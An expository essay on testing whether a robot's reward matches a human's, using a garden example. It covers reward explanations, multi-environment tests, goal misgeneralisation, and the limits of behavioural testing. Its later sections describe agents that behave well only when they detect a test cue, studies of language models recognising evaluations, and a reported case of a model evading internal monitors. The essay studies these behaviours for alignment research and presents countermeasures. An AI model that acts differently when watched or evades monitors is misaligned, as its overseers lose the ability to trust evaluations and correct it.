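A person who sees only actions can't tell why the robot chose them. In *REVEALE*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) therefore ask the robot to explain its reward. Their example is a self-driving car that has learned from drivers who stop for people walking dogs. The data contain no dogs without people, so they are consistent with both a reward for stopping only when a person and a dog are present and a reward for stopping when either is. In a state with a person and two dogs, both rewards make the car stop, so an action query there would not show which one it had learned.

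In their test, the robot answers the query "explain the reward at state s" by reporting the reward and how much each feature contributes to it. If dogs by themselves contribute very little, the person can see that the car may not stop for a lone dog, even though nobody has tested it with one. When she rejects an explanation, the robot shows her others from different reward functions that fit its data, and she picks the one closest to her own view. The robot then updates its posterior and tries again until she approves every explanation.

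One kind of explanation measures how fast the reward changes as each feature changes. If the reward is a weighted sum, these rates are the weights and are the same in every state, so a single explanation gives the tester as much information as asking for the robot's weights directly. It would also expose the robot that avoids mud, as long as the robot's list of features includes mud. Another kind, the saliency map, shows the size of each weight but not its sign, so the owner's weights would appear as (1, 10), the same as those of a robot that is rewarded for trampling flowers.

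The longer paper, *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), found that this difference matters in practice. In a simulated version of the dog example, a robot that learned only from ranked trajectories earned an average reward of −4.19 in new situations, where the best possible was −2.00. Adding feedback on explanations that showed signs raised the average to −2.01, while adding feedback on saliency maps lowered it to −15.6. More trajectories did not solve the problem, because they came from the same source and still contained no lone dogs.

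For a rational robot with weights in the aligned reward polytope, Lemma 1 covers even states the robot has never visited. Mahmud and colleagues therefore seem to overstate their objection when they argue that value alignment verification can only check situations that occur in training. The objection applies better to a test made from a limited set of trajectories, which may never separate two features that always occur together.

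Their guarantees assume that the person's feedback is correct and that she and the robot measure the similarity of explanations in the same way. A follow-up, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), leaves the case where the person makes mistakes to future work. The final pass is also weaker evidence because the robot keeps changing its reward function until it passes. Unless the explanations reveal all the reward function's weights, a tester should hold back some states for a fresh test.

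Explanations of a reward function also have the same weakness as asking for its weights. The owner would approve explanations of the reward function of the robot with the short-sighted planner, but that robot would still walk through her flowers at J2.

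## Whether a pass carries over to other environments

Right answers in one environment, however many, don't show that a robot's rewards match the human's. Suppose the garden had no J2, the only junction where robot A makes a mistake. Robot A would then be exactly aligned, and a tester who queried every junction would rightly pass it. If the gardener later added J2, the same robot with the same reward function would be misaligned.

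*Value Alignment Verification* defines a rational robot as exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward function is also optimal under the human's. Which policies are optimal depends on the environment. Without J2, a robot is aligned if it penalises path cells and penalises bed cells more than three times as much; with J2, the threshold rises to eight times. The robot with a bed penalty of 15 is aligned in both gardens, but at a new junction with a twelve-cell detour, it would take the detour rather than cross one bed cell, and lose 2.

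*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why behaviour doesn't reveal a reward function. The first, *representational unidentifiability*, covers multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to every state, which changes no choice in any environment. (In the garden, this is true of addition only if the robot keeps collecting the added amount at the gate forever. Otherwise, longer routes become more attractive.) It also covers constant rewards, including zero, which are compatible with any behaviour. In the second, *experimental unidentifiability*, two reward functions lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one observed. Robot A's reward function and the human's are such a pair in the garden without J2. More queries there can't distinguish them, but a query in another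 garden can.

Some differences remain hidden even if the tester can ask any kind of question. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* for environments where the possible trips never differ in a feature, or combination of features, that matters elsewhere. In a garden without muddy cells, for example, comparing trips reveals nothing about a robot's dislike of mud. A pass can also be misleading when this condition doesn't hold, as with robot A. Even without J2, the trips differ in both path cells and bed cells, but no detour is long enough to make A cut through the flowers.

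### A test in two constructed environments

If the tester knows every garden where the robot will work, he can combine the inequalities that define each garden's aligned reward polytope. A rational robot whose reward weights satisfy all of these inequalities is exactly aligned in all of those gardens. Brown and colleagues suggest this extension but leave it to future work.

Without such a list, the tester can try to pin down the rewards themselves. Suppose he builds two new junctions, each with a choice between one bed cell and a detour. The detour is nine cells long at J5 and eleven at J6, so the human wants the robot to go round at J5 and through the bed at J6. A rational robot that does both must have weights with

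$$9w_p \ge w_b \ge 11w_p.$$

Unless both weights are zero, path cells must carry a penalty, and the penalty for a bed cell must be between 9 and 11 times as large. Robots A and D fail at J5, and the robot with a bed penalty of 15 fails at J6. Two queries are enough because the tester already knows the human's ratio and only has to check that the robot's ratio is close.

*Value Alignment Verification* applies the same idea to every state at once in Theorem 2. The paper claims that two queries can determine whether a rational robot is ε-aligned in all environments with the same states and human reward function, even if the environments differ in their actions, transitions, discounts and starting states. The reward functions don't have to be weighted sums of known features, so the test could also detect the robot that avoids mud.

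The test first needs a common scale. It puts each reward function R on a scale from 0 for its worst state to 1 for its best:

$$[R](s) = \frac{R(s) - \min R}{\max R - \min R}$$

This is Amin and Singh's formula. The appendix of *Value Alignment Verification* has a maximum where the first minimum should be. That would put the rewards between −1 and 0, but the proof there uses the scale from 0 to 1.

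In both test environments, the robot has two choices in each state. It can stay there forever, or it can take a gamble that leads to the human's best state with probability α and to her worst state with probability 1 − α. Wherever the gamble takes it, the robot remains forever. The best and worst states themselves offer no real choice. For a robot with reward function R′, staying in s is at least as good as gambling if

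$$R'(s) \ge \alpha R'(s_{\max}) + (1-\alpha)R'(s_{\min}).$$

Suppose γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and the human's normalised reward for some state is 0.4. The test allows an error of ε(1 − γ)/2 = 0.05 in each direction. In one environment, the gamble reaches the best state with probability 0.35, so the robot should stay. In the other, the probability is 0.45, so the robot should gamble. If the robot does both, its normalised reward for the state is between 0.35 and 0.45.

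This conclusion requires the robot to agree with the human about which states are best and worst. The tester can't observe that agreement directly, but the robot's two answers imply it. Staying shows that the robot values the state at least as highly as the gamble at 0.35, and gambling shows that it values the state no more highly than the gamble at 0.45. So raising the chance of reaching the human's best state from 0.35 to 0.45 can't make the gamble worse for the robot. The robot must therefore value her best state at least as highly as her worst one, and value every state with two right answers somewhere between them.

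### From similar rewards to a small loss

Lemma 2 turns these limits on rewards into a limit on loss. If R and R′ differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, a rational robot with reward function R′ is ε-aligned in every environment with that discount. The proof compares how the two reward functions value two policies:

1. An error of 0.05 per step adds up to at most 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 over an endless trip. The robot can therefore undervalue the human's best policy by at most 0.5.
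2. For the same reason, it can overvalue its own policy by at most 0.5.
3. The robot considers its own policy at least as good as the human's best one. By the human's standard, its policy can therefore be worse by at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The constructed environments also avoid the two problems that make ordinary action queries less informative: ties and later plans. A tie at one of the limits is harmless because the robot's reward is allowed to lie exactly on that limit. The robot makes no further decisions after a gamble, so a right choice can't be part of a wrong plan.

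Learning the robot's reward function requires observing more policies than the test does. Amin and Singh use similar choices to find the agent's best and worst states by elimination, then find every other state's reward by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The number of policies they need to observe grows with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision. With 1,000 states and an error of at most 0.05, they need about 24 policies, compared with two for the test.

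In both methods, however, each "query" is a whole policy. A tester who can ask for only one action at a time needs answers in 998 states in each of the two environments, or 1,996 altogether. The learning method needs about 6,000 such answers, because it makes fewer comparisons in each round of elimination. The test therefore needs only a third as many, but that number grows in proportion to the number of states. By contrast, the tester who could rely on two known features made only two queries, at J5 and J6.

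### Where the theorem needs repair

The theorem covers any "rational agent", including a robot with constant reward. Such a robot is indifferent between staying and gambling, so it may stay in the first environment and gamble in the second. It then passes, although it may do anything in other environments. The proof fails for this robot because it divides by the robot's reward range, which is zero. Amin and Singh exclude constant rewards from their theorem, and the test needs the same exception. A robot that broke ties by tossing a coin would almost never pass with 1,000 states, but one that followed a suitable lookup table always would.

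The claim about different discounts also needs qualifying, because the gambles depend on γ. Suppose a robot has a normalised reward of 0.36 for a state where the human has 0.4. In the test for γ = 0.9, it answers both queries at that state correctly. In another environment with γ = 0.99, it may accept a gamble with a probability of 0.37, which the human values at 0.03 less per step than staying. Over an endless trip, this loses about 3, which exceeds the tolerance of 1. The tester must therefore build the gambles for the largest discount the robot will face. If discounts can be arbitrarily close to 1, no single margin is small enough, because the permitted error shrinks towards zero.

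The tolerance must also be on the normalised scale, which is not stated in the appendix. In the garden, the human's rewards range from −10 for a bed cell to 0 for the gate, so a tolerance of 1 on the normalised scale allows a loss of 10 on the original scale. To limit the loss to one extra path cell, the tester must set ε = 0.1. With γ = 0.9, this reduces the permitted error in each reward to 0.005.

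Failing the test doesn't prove that a robot is misaligned, although the theorem is that the test "determines" alignment. The proof only covers robots that give all the right answers. In one counterexample, each environment has one path cell, one bed cell and the gate, again with γ = 0.9 and a normalised tolerance of 1. The human's normalised reward for the path cell is 0.9, so the gambles have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.95. Robot A's is 0.8, so it gambles in both environments and fails. But A undervalues path cells by just 0.1 and agrees with the human about the other two states. It can undervalue the human's best policy by at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 and never overvalues its own policy, so it is aligned within this tolerance in every such environment.

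Even a robot with exactly the human's reward function can fail the test. If two bed cells are equally bad, one of the gambles from the second leads to the first with certainty. Staying and moving are then equally good, but the test accepts only staying.

Building the test environments may be the hardest part. Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic to assume that an experimenter can freely shape an agent's environment. For example, nobody can build a path cell from which a real robot has a 0.85 probability of moving to the gate and staying there forever, and otherwise gets stuck in a flower bed. A simulation could offer such choices, but a robot might recognise such a strange environment as a test and act differently there.

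Amin and Singh therefore also study an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed list of environments. At each step, their algorithm picks the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions, whatever the agent does. They tested it on 10-by-10 grids where the experimenter could add walls. The agent's rewards ranged from 0 to 10, and even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 in some cell. A tester could change a garden in a similar way, for example by blocking a short path to create a longer detour like the one at J2.

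### Choosing environments for teaching

Larian and colleagues choose environments for a teacher who knows the right reward function. Their method, hierarchical set cover optimal teaching (HSCOT), extends set cover optimal teaching from one environment to several. It first lists every inequality on the reward weights that feedback in any of the training environments could provide. It then picks environments one at a time, each time taking the one that covers the most remaining inequalities. Finally, it chooses the feedback within those environments in the same greedy way.

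The feedback can be a demonstration, a comparison of two trajectories, a correction of the robot's trajectory or an emergency stop. In an example gridworld, demonstrations left the least doubt about the reward function when there were only five pieces of feedback, because each demonstration shows which action is best in every state it visits. Comparisons left the least doubt when feedback was unlimited. Comparisons can also rank two bad trajectories, whereas a demonstration only shows that the best trajectory beats the others.

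The experiments used two kinds of small map, a plain gridworld and one with lava, with 50 layouts of each. Larian and colleagues kept ten layouts back and measured how much reward a learner lost on them after lessons on the others. They compared HSCOT with a teacher that picked the same amount of feedback at random, and repeated everything ten times:

| | HSCOT | Random feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on new gridworld layouts | zero | higher for every kind of feedback |
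| Loss on new lava layouts | close to zero | higher for every kind of feedback |
| Share of the inequalities covered | all | a small fraction |
| Average number of layouts used, depending on map and feedback | 4.3 to 12.0 | 5.2 to 15.0 |

The random teacher usually used more layouts and still taught less, so variety alone isn't enough, and the layouts have to reveal different trade-offs. The test conditions were also favourable, because the new layouts came from the same generator as the old ones, moves had no random outcomes, and the teacher made no mistakes. Larian and colleagues leave continuous tasks and unreliable human feedback to future work.

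HSCOT is a teaching method, and its paper describes *Value Alignment Verification* as the complementary problem of "machine testing". The experiments measure how well a learner performs after its lesson, not how many misaligned robots a test would catch. A tester could still use HSCOT's way of selecting environments and turn the lessons into a test, as Brown and colleagues did with lessons from a single environment.

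### Goal misgeneralisation in trained agents

Robot A is invented, but training can produce agents like it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on video games in which two goals called for the same behaviour, then changed the games so that the goals called for different behaviour. In CoinRun, an agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was using them for something other than the reward it had trained on, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

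In the training levels, the coin is always at the end, so an agent that seeks the coin and one that just heads for the end act alike. Action queries can distinguish them only in a level with the coin somewhere else, but one such level is enough. A few such levels also make a difference in training. When just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much more likely to go for it in the test.

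Another experiment rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key, although half were useless.

Langosco and colleagues also found a disagreement inside the CoinRun agent between the critic, which estimates values, and the actor, which chooses actions. The critic gave the highest values to places next to the wall at the end of a level. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 runs where it got that far. A tester who relied on the critic's values would have predicted the wrong behaviour, while an action query just before the wall would have shown what the agent did.

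*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea to systems trained by other methods. Its definition requires an agent to have the abilities needed for the intended goal but to act consistently with a different one. The agent need not represent that other goal internally or "desire" it, so the definition concerns behaviour, as alignment does in an action-query test. The coin remains the standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how AI models can become misaligned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that training in an environment that fits two substantially different goals may produce an agent that follows the wrong one elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

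*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls an environment "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for a substitute goal is also optimal for the true one, which is the same condition as exact alignment. The garden without J2 fits this definition. The paper proves that training for the highest average reward can produce an agent that follows the substitute goal if distinguishing environments are rare enough. When one trip in 100 starts at J2, for example, robot A's average loss is only 0.02, and training may not be precise enough to remove it.

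Their alternative is to train against an adversary who repeatedly chooses the environments where the agent loses the most compared with the best possible policy. If the worst such loss is within ε of the lowest achievable, the agent loses at most ε on average under any mixture of the environments the adversary could choose. In gridworld experiments, methods based on this idea misgeneralised less often than standard training but still failed in some cases. The guarantee also requires the reward function to be correct in the rare environments that matter most. A tester who looks for such environments likewise needs the human's reward function to be correct there.

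A tester who wants to predict answers in new environments would want to know whether trained agents behave consistently there. Jason Brown and Young (2026; not the Daniel Brown of *Value Alignment Verification*) studied this with 108 agents in small mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, and most then learned to reach another. The researchers put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to give every object a single score, then used the scores to predict the agent's more frequent choice in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right about 90 percent of the time.

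This gives some support to the assumption that a trained agent acts as if it maximised a reward function, even where its training never required consistent preferences. But exact alignment allows neither errors nor random choices. A tester who relied on the scores would be wrong about one pair in ten, and the scores come from a model in which agents choose partly at random.

Agents also generally paid more attention to shape than to colour, and they still valued features of the first object after training on the second, even when the two had nothing in common. When the objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. A tester who knows what a robot learned earlier can choose environments accordingly, for example by placing an object it once learned to reach next to the one the human wants it to reach now.

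## Whether the robot will act later as it answered in the test

A robot can answer every test question correctly in the garden where it will work and still trample the flowers on its first ordinary trip. Every conclusion drawn so far from a passed test depends on the assumption that the robot will later follow the policy the tester queried, which rules this case out. For the assumption to hold, the robot's action must depend only on the present state, the robot must have stopped learning, and nothing it perceives may mark the situation as a test. A staged junction must look to the robot like a real one. If the tester asks the robot what it would do instead of watching it act, the robot must also do what it says.

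### Robots with a memory

*Value Alignment Verification* defines a policy as a function of the current state, but a real robot's actions may also depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot counts its visits to J2, goes round the bed on the first 300 and cuts through on all later ones. A tester who queries it there 300 times gets 300 right answers. By the 3/n rule, he can be 95 percent confident that it errs at J2 less than 1 percent of the time, yet it will be wrong on every later visit. The rule fails because it assumes that each query has the same chance of a wrong answer, while this robot's chance goes from zero to one after the 300th visit.

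The tester can keep the definition by treating the robot's memory as part of the state. J2 on the first visit and J2 on the 301st are then different states, and he has queried only some of them. But ten yes-or-no facts in memory turn each junction into 1,024 states, and with a black-box policy he can neither see nor set those facts. He could restart the robot before each query, but the test would then show what a freshly started robot does, which is enough only if someone also restarts it before each real trip.

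A robot whose actions depend on the past can still be aligned. For example, one that alternates between left and right at J4 is exactly aligned, because both routes are optimal. Language-model agents' actions normally depend on the past, since the model's input usually includes the conversation so far.

### What a robot says and what it does

Suppose the tester asks a robot which way it would go at J2, and it replies "round". If a language model produces the reply and a separate planner steers the robot, the tester has learned nothing about the planner. Economists draw a similar distinction between *stated preferences*, which people report, and *revealed preferences*, which show in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, comparing the general principles they state with their decisions in concrete situations.

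In *DelegationBench* (2026), models asked the user for permission far less often when they carried out a task than when they judged an action shown to them, even though they could always have asked. But the models carrying out a task also saw no proposed action, answered in a different format and read nothing about permission, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the drop. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) similarly warns that asking a model whether it needs a tool may give a misleading picture of when it uses one.

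*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found much closer agreement between models' stated decisions and their actions. When a program searched two models' free-form reasoning for their decisions, the models seemed to act against them in 26.4 and 22.0 percent of cases. When the models had to mark each decision with an explicit tag, the figures fell to 0.7 and 1.8 percent. In the free-form reasoning, the program had often mistaken an option mentioned in passing for the model's decision.

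These results are compatible. What an agent says it will do just before acting, in the same situation, is probably a better guide to its action than its opinion about a case someone describes to it. An action query put in words is more like asking for such an opinion. The tester can avoid the problem by watching the robot act instead of asking it, at least in the garden, where he can easily see which way it turns. In *DelegationBench*, even recognising the action was difficult, and a strict rule that compared every detail accepted only 600 of 1,011 calls to the proposed tool.

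*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies a setting closer to the garden, in which an agent moves through a grid world described in text and the optimal actions are known. The paper estimates what the agent believes about its state and what it prefers, then checks whether its actions fit. When the agent acts wrongly, this helps show whether it misjudged where it was or failed to act on what it knew.

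### Staged states and later learning

Watching the robot doesn't help if the tester stages the state badly. Suppose he builds a copy of J2 in a warehouse, with plastic flowers. The robot classifies the stiff stems as a fence and goes around them. In the real garden it detects no fence and drives through the flower bed. This can happen even if the robot doesn't detect that it is being tested, because the two junctions are the same state on the tester's list but give the robot's policy different inputs.

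Even a test at a perfect copy of J2 shows only what the robot does at the time of the test. *Value Alignment Verification* deals with robots that have already learned a policy or a reward function. Suppose a robot starts with the human's weights but keeps learning, and the gardener praises it for quick trips. Its penalty for a bed cell gradually falls from 10. The robot cuts through the bed at J2 once the penalty is below 8, and also at J1 once the penalty is below 3. The original test did not reveal this risk because it showed only which way the robot turned.

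### Cues that mark a test

Suppose a robot takes an optimal action at every junction while the tester's van is parked at the gate, but cuts through the bed at J1 and J2 when the van is gone. The four junctions, each with or without the van, make eight situations. Only the four with the van occur in a test, so the tester can query every junction a thousand times without seeing a mistake.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a theorem about agents of this kind. An *evaluation regime* E is a finite test procedure, which determines the histories of inputs and actions that the tester can observe. A *signal* Z is information available to the agent that correlates with the regime, such as the sight of the van. An agent is *evaluation-aware* if its actions depend on such a signal. The definition requires no belief or intention, so the word "aware" is slightly misleading.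 It covers both an agent that hides its aims during tests and one that has merely come to rely on some feature of the test site.

An *alignment hypothesis* θ specifies how an agent behaves after every possible history, for example through a reward function. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under E if every possible test record has the same probability under both. The hypotheses indistinguishable from the true one form its *indistinguishability set*.

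The theorem makes three assumptions. The tester observes only a finite set of histories, the possible policies include some that depend on the signal, and there are two hypotheses θ and θ′ whose policies agree throughout the test but differ somewhere outside it. The argument then takes four steps:

1. The probability of a history in the test is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the agent's actions, averaged over the values of the signal during tests:

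$$P_\theta(\text{history}) = \sum_{z} q(z)\; T_1 A_1^{\theta}(z)\; T_2 A_2^{\theta}(z) \cdots T_n A_n^{\theta}(z)$$

2. Here $q(z)$ is the probability that the signal has the value z during a test. $T_i$ is the probability of the tester's i-th input and $A_i^{\theta}(z)$ that of the agent's response to it, both given everything that came before. The test procedure is the same for both hypotheses, and so are the action probabilities for every history and signal value that can occur in the test. Both hypotheses therefore give each history the same probability.
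3. A test record consists of such histories or of scores computed from them, so each record also has the same probability under both.
4. A rule for passing or failing the agent can use only the record. It therefore passes an agent of either kind with the same probability.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two hypotheses agree throughout a test, the test can't separate them, whether or not there is a signal. This is why Robot B already passes every test that leaves out J1. With a signal, however, the tester may be unable to fix the problem by testing more. If a robot follows a lookup table, he can query the remaining states or use a random sample to bound its error rate. For the robot that responds to the van, more queries only repeat the four situations he has already seen, and a random sample contains none of the others. Even unlimited queries wouldn't expose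 this robot, though they would expose one that makes random mistakes, as in Proposition 1.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with hand-written agents that have to cross a grid with lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts in ordinary use. A robust agent avoids the lava everywhere, while a second agent takes a risky shortcut if it sees few guardrails. Each made 100,000 simulated runs in both settings:

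| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Depends on guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Eight failures in 100,000 independent runs would let a tester conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.015 percent. This limit applies only to layouts with guardrails. Santos-Grueiro also showed that standard training methods can produce a language model that follows one rule when it is told it is being tested and another when it isn't. The result doesn't show that such models arise by accident.

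The theorem doesn't consider how reliable the cue is, but the paper also gives a bound that does:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z; \mathbf{R})}$$

V is the largest possible difference between the probability of an action in tests and in ordinary use. R indicates whether the situation is a test, with both cases equally likely, and I(Z; R) measures how much the signal reveals about R. Suppose the van is at the gate on 55 percent of test trips and 45 percent of ordinary ones. The signal then carries about 0.005 units of information (measured with natural logarithms), so V is at most 0.10. A robot that cuts through at J2 whenever the van is away would do so on 55 percent of ordinary trips and 45 percent of test trips. If the van comes and goes independently of earlier trips, ten queries would almost certainly detect this behavior. If the van is there only during tests, and during all of them, the bound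 is 1.18, which does not limit V because a difference in probabilities cannot exceed 1.

The second assumption of Santos-Grueiro's theorem fails if none of the possible policies can respond to the context, and the tester may then be able to identify the agent's policy. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that testing is useless or that a well-behaved agent is deceiving its tester.

### How often language models recognise tests

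In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models about 750 records of tests and real use and asked which were which. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models recognise tests better.

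Such scores show what models can do when someone asks. Developers and outside evaluators have also looked for signs that models recognise tests without a prompt. Li and colleagues cite the first two results in the table below, and Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, cite the others:

| What the developer or evaluator examined | Sign of recognition | How often |
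|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Apollo Research's tests | written reasoning about evaluations | up to a third of the runs in which the model schemed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training | stated in words | rose from 20% to 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test | stated in words | about 9% of transcripts |
| Anthropic's study of a set of software problems | internal representations | about 26% of problems |
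| Anthropic's study of a test for destructive coding | internal representations | 16% |
| Anthropic's study of real conversations | internal representations | under 1% |

The rows differ in model, task and method, so they don't form a trend. A model's written reasoning also understates how often it recognises a test. Anthropic describes the rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stresses that its measure counts only written reasoning about grading or monitoring.

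A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they introduced reasoning about evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study with a contrasting result, in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

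An agent that recognises a test can also behave worse in it than in real use. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it detects that its actions there have no consequences. Similarly, a robot that recognises plastic flowers may drive over them but still go round real ones. The tester would count this as a wrong answer, but it doesn't prove that the robot will do harm in the garden.

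These figures come from text and coding tasks, so they are weak evidence about a robot with a small steering network and no concept of a test. Such a robot's actions can still depend on a cue, as those of the agent that looked for guardrails did, and action queries may give it an unusually clear cue. On an ordinary trip, a robot reaches J2 by driving there, but in a test someone may set it down at the junction and pick it up after one move. A robot with a few seconds of memory can distinguish the two. Action queries let the tester examine rare states directly, but this makes the test less like real use.

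### Watching, retesting and looking inside

The tester could instead watch the robot at work and look up the action gap of each choice it makes. The situations aren't staged, and if a camera records every trip, the robot can't tell from the camera which trips are tests. But the tester sees a trampled flower bed only after the damage is done, and he learns nothing about states the robot doesn't reach. If one trip in 100 starts at J2, he needs about 30,000 trips to see 300 choices there.

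OpenAI automatically monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour wherever the model uses tools outside the company. It also reports that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. A camera at J2 would be harder to evade because it records the action itself.

A tester should keep results from tests separate from results from ordinary trips. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average over both can't reveal a difference between them. For example, an agent that is always right in tests and always wrong in use has the same average as one that is right half the time in both. The researchers define the *evaluation differential* as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in use. In their example, an agent schemes in 5 percent of test runs, which seems well below a limit of 10 percent. But if the differential is −20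 percentage points, the agent schemes 25 percent of the time in use.

The tester can also make his tests look more like ordinary trips. He could leave his van at home and block a path so that the robot drives to J2 by itself. The less the robot's input reveals about the test, the less its behaviour can differ afterwards.

Learning can change the robot's policy, so the tester should repeat the test after each update. If he expects the robot's penalty for bed cells to gradually decrease, he should retest J2 first, because the robot's answer changes there long before it changes at J1. A robot that learns continuously may change again before the next test. Retesting also doesn't help if the robot responds to a cue that is present in every test.

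To find out whether a robot responds to such a cue, the tester may need to examine its internal computations. Santos-Grueiro argues that two agents that act identically in a test may differ in these computations, so a record of them could tell the agents apart. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers applied to the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on the scale used in *EvalDetectBench*. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that this information affects what the models do.

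Researchers can check whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by changing the model's internal activity. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), suppressing the information that distinguishes tests from ordinary use disrupted some of the behaviour that depended on that information. The effect varied between models, and the paper doesn't present the method as a guarantee of alignment.

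The tester may get a firmer answer with a simple robot. If its steering program receives only the junction number, keeps no memory and can't change itself, then neither the van nor the number of earlier trips can affect its choices. The tester can check this from the program's inputs, without understanding how it picks a route. Checking the inputs is not enough for a robot that steers by camera, because the image that shows the flower bed may also show the van.
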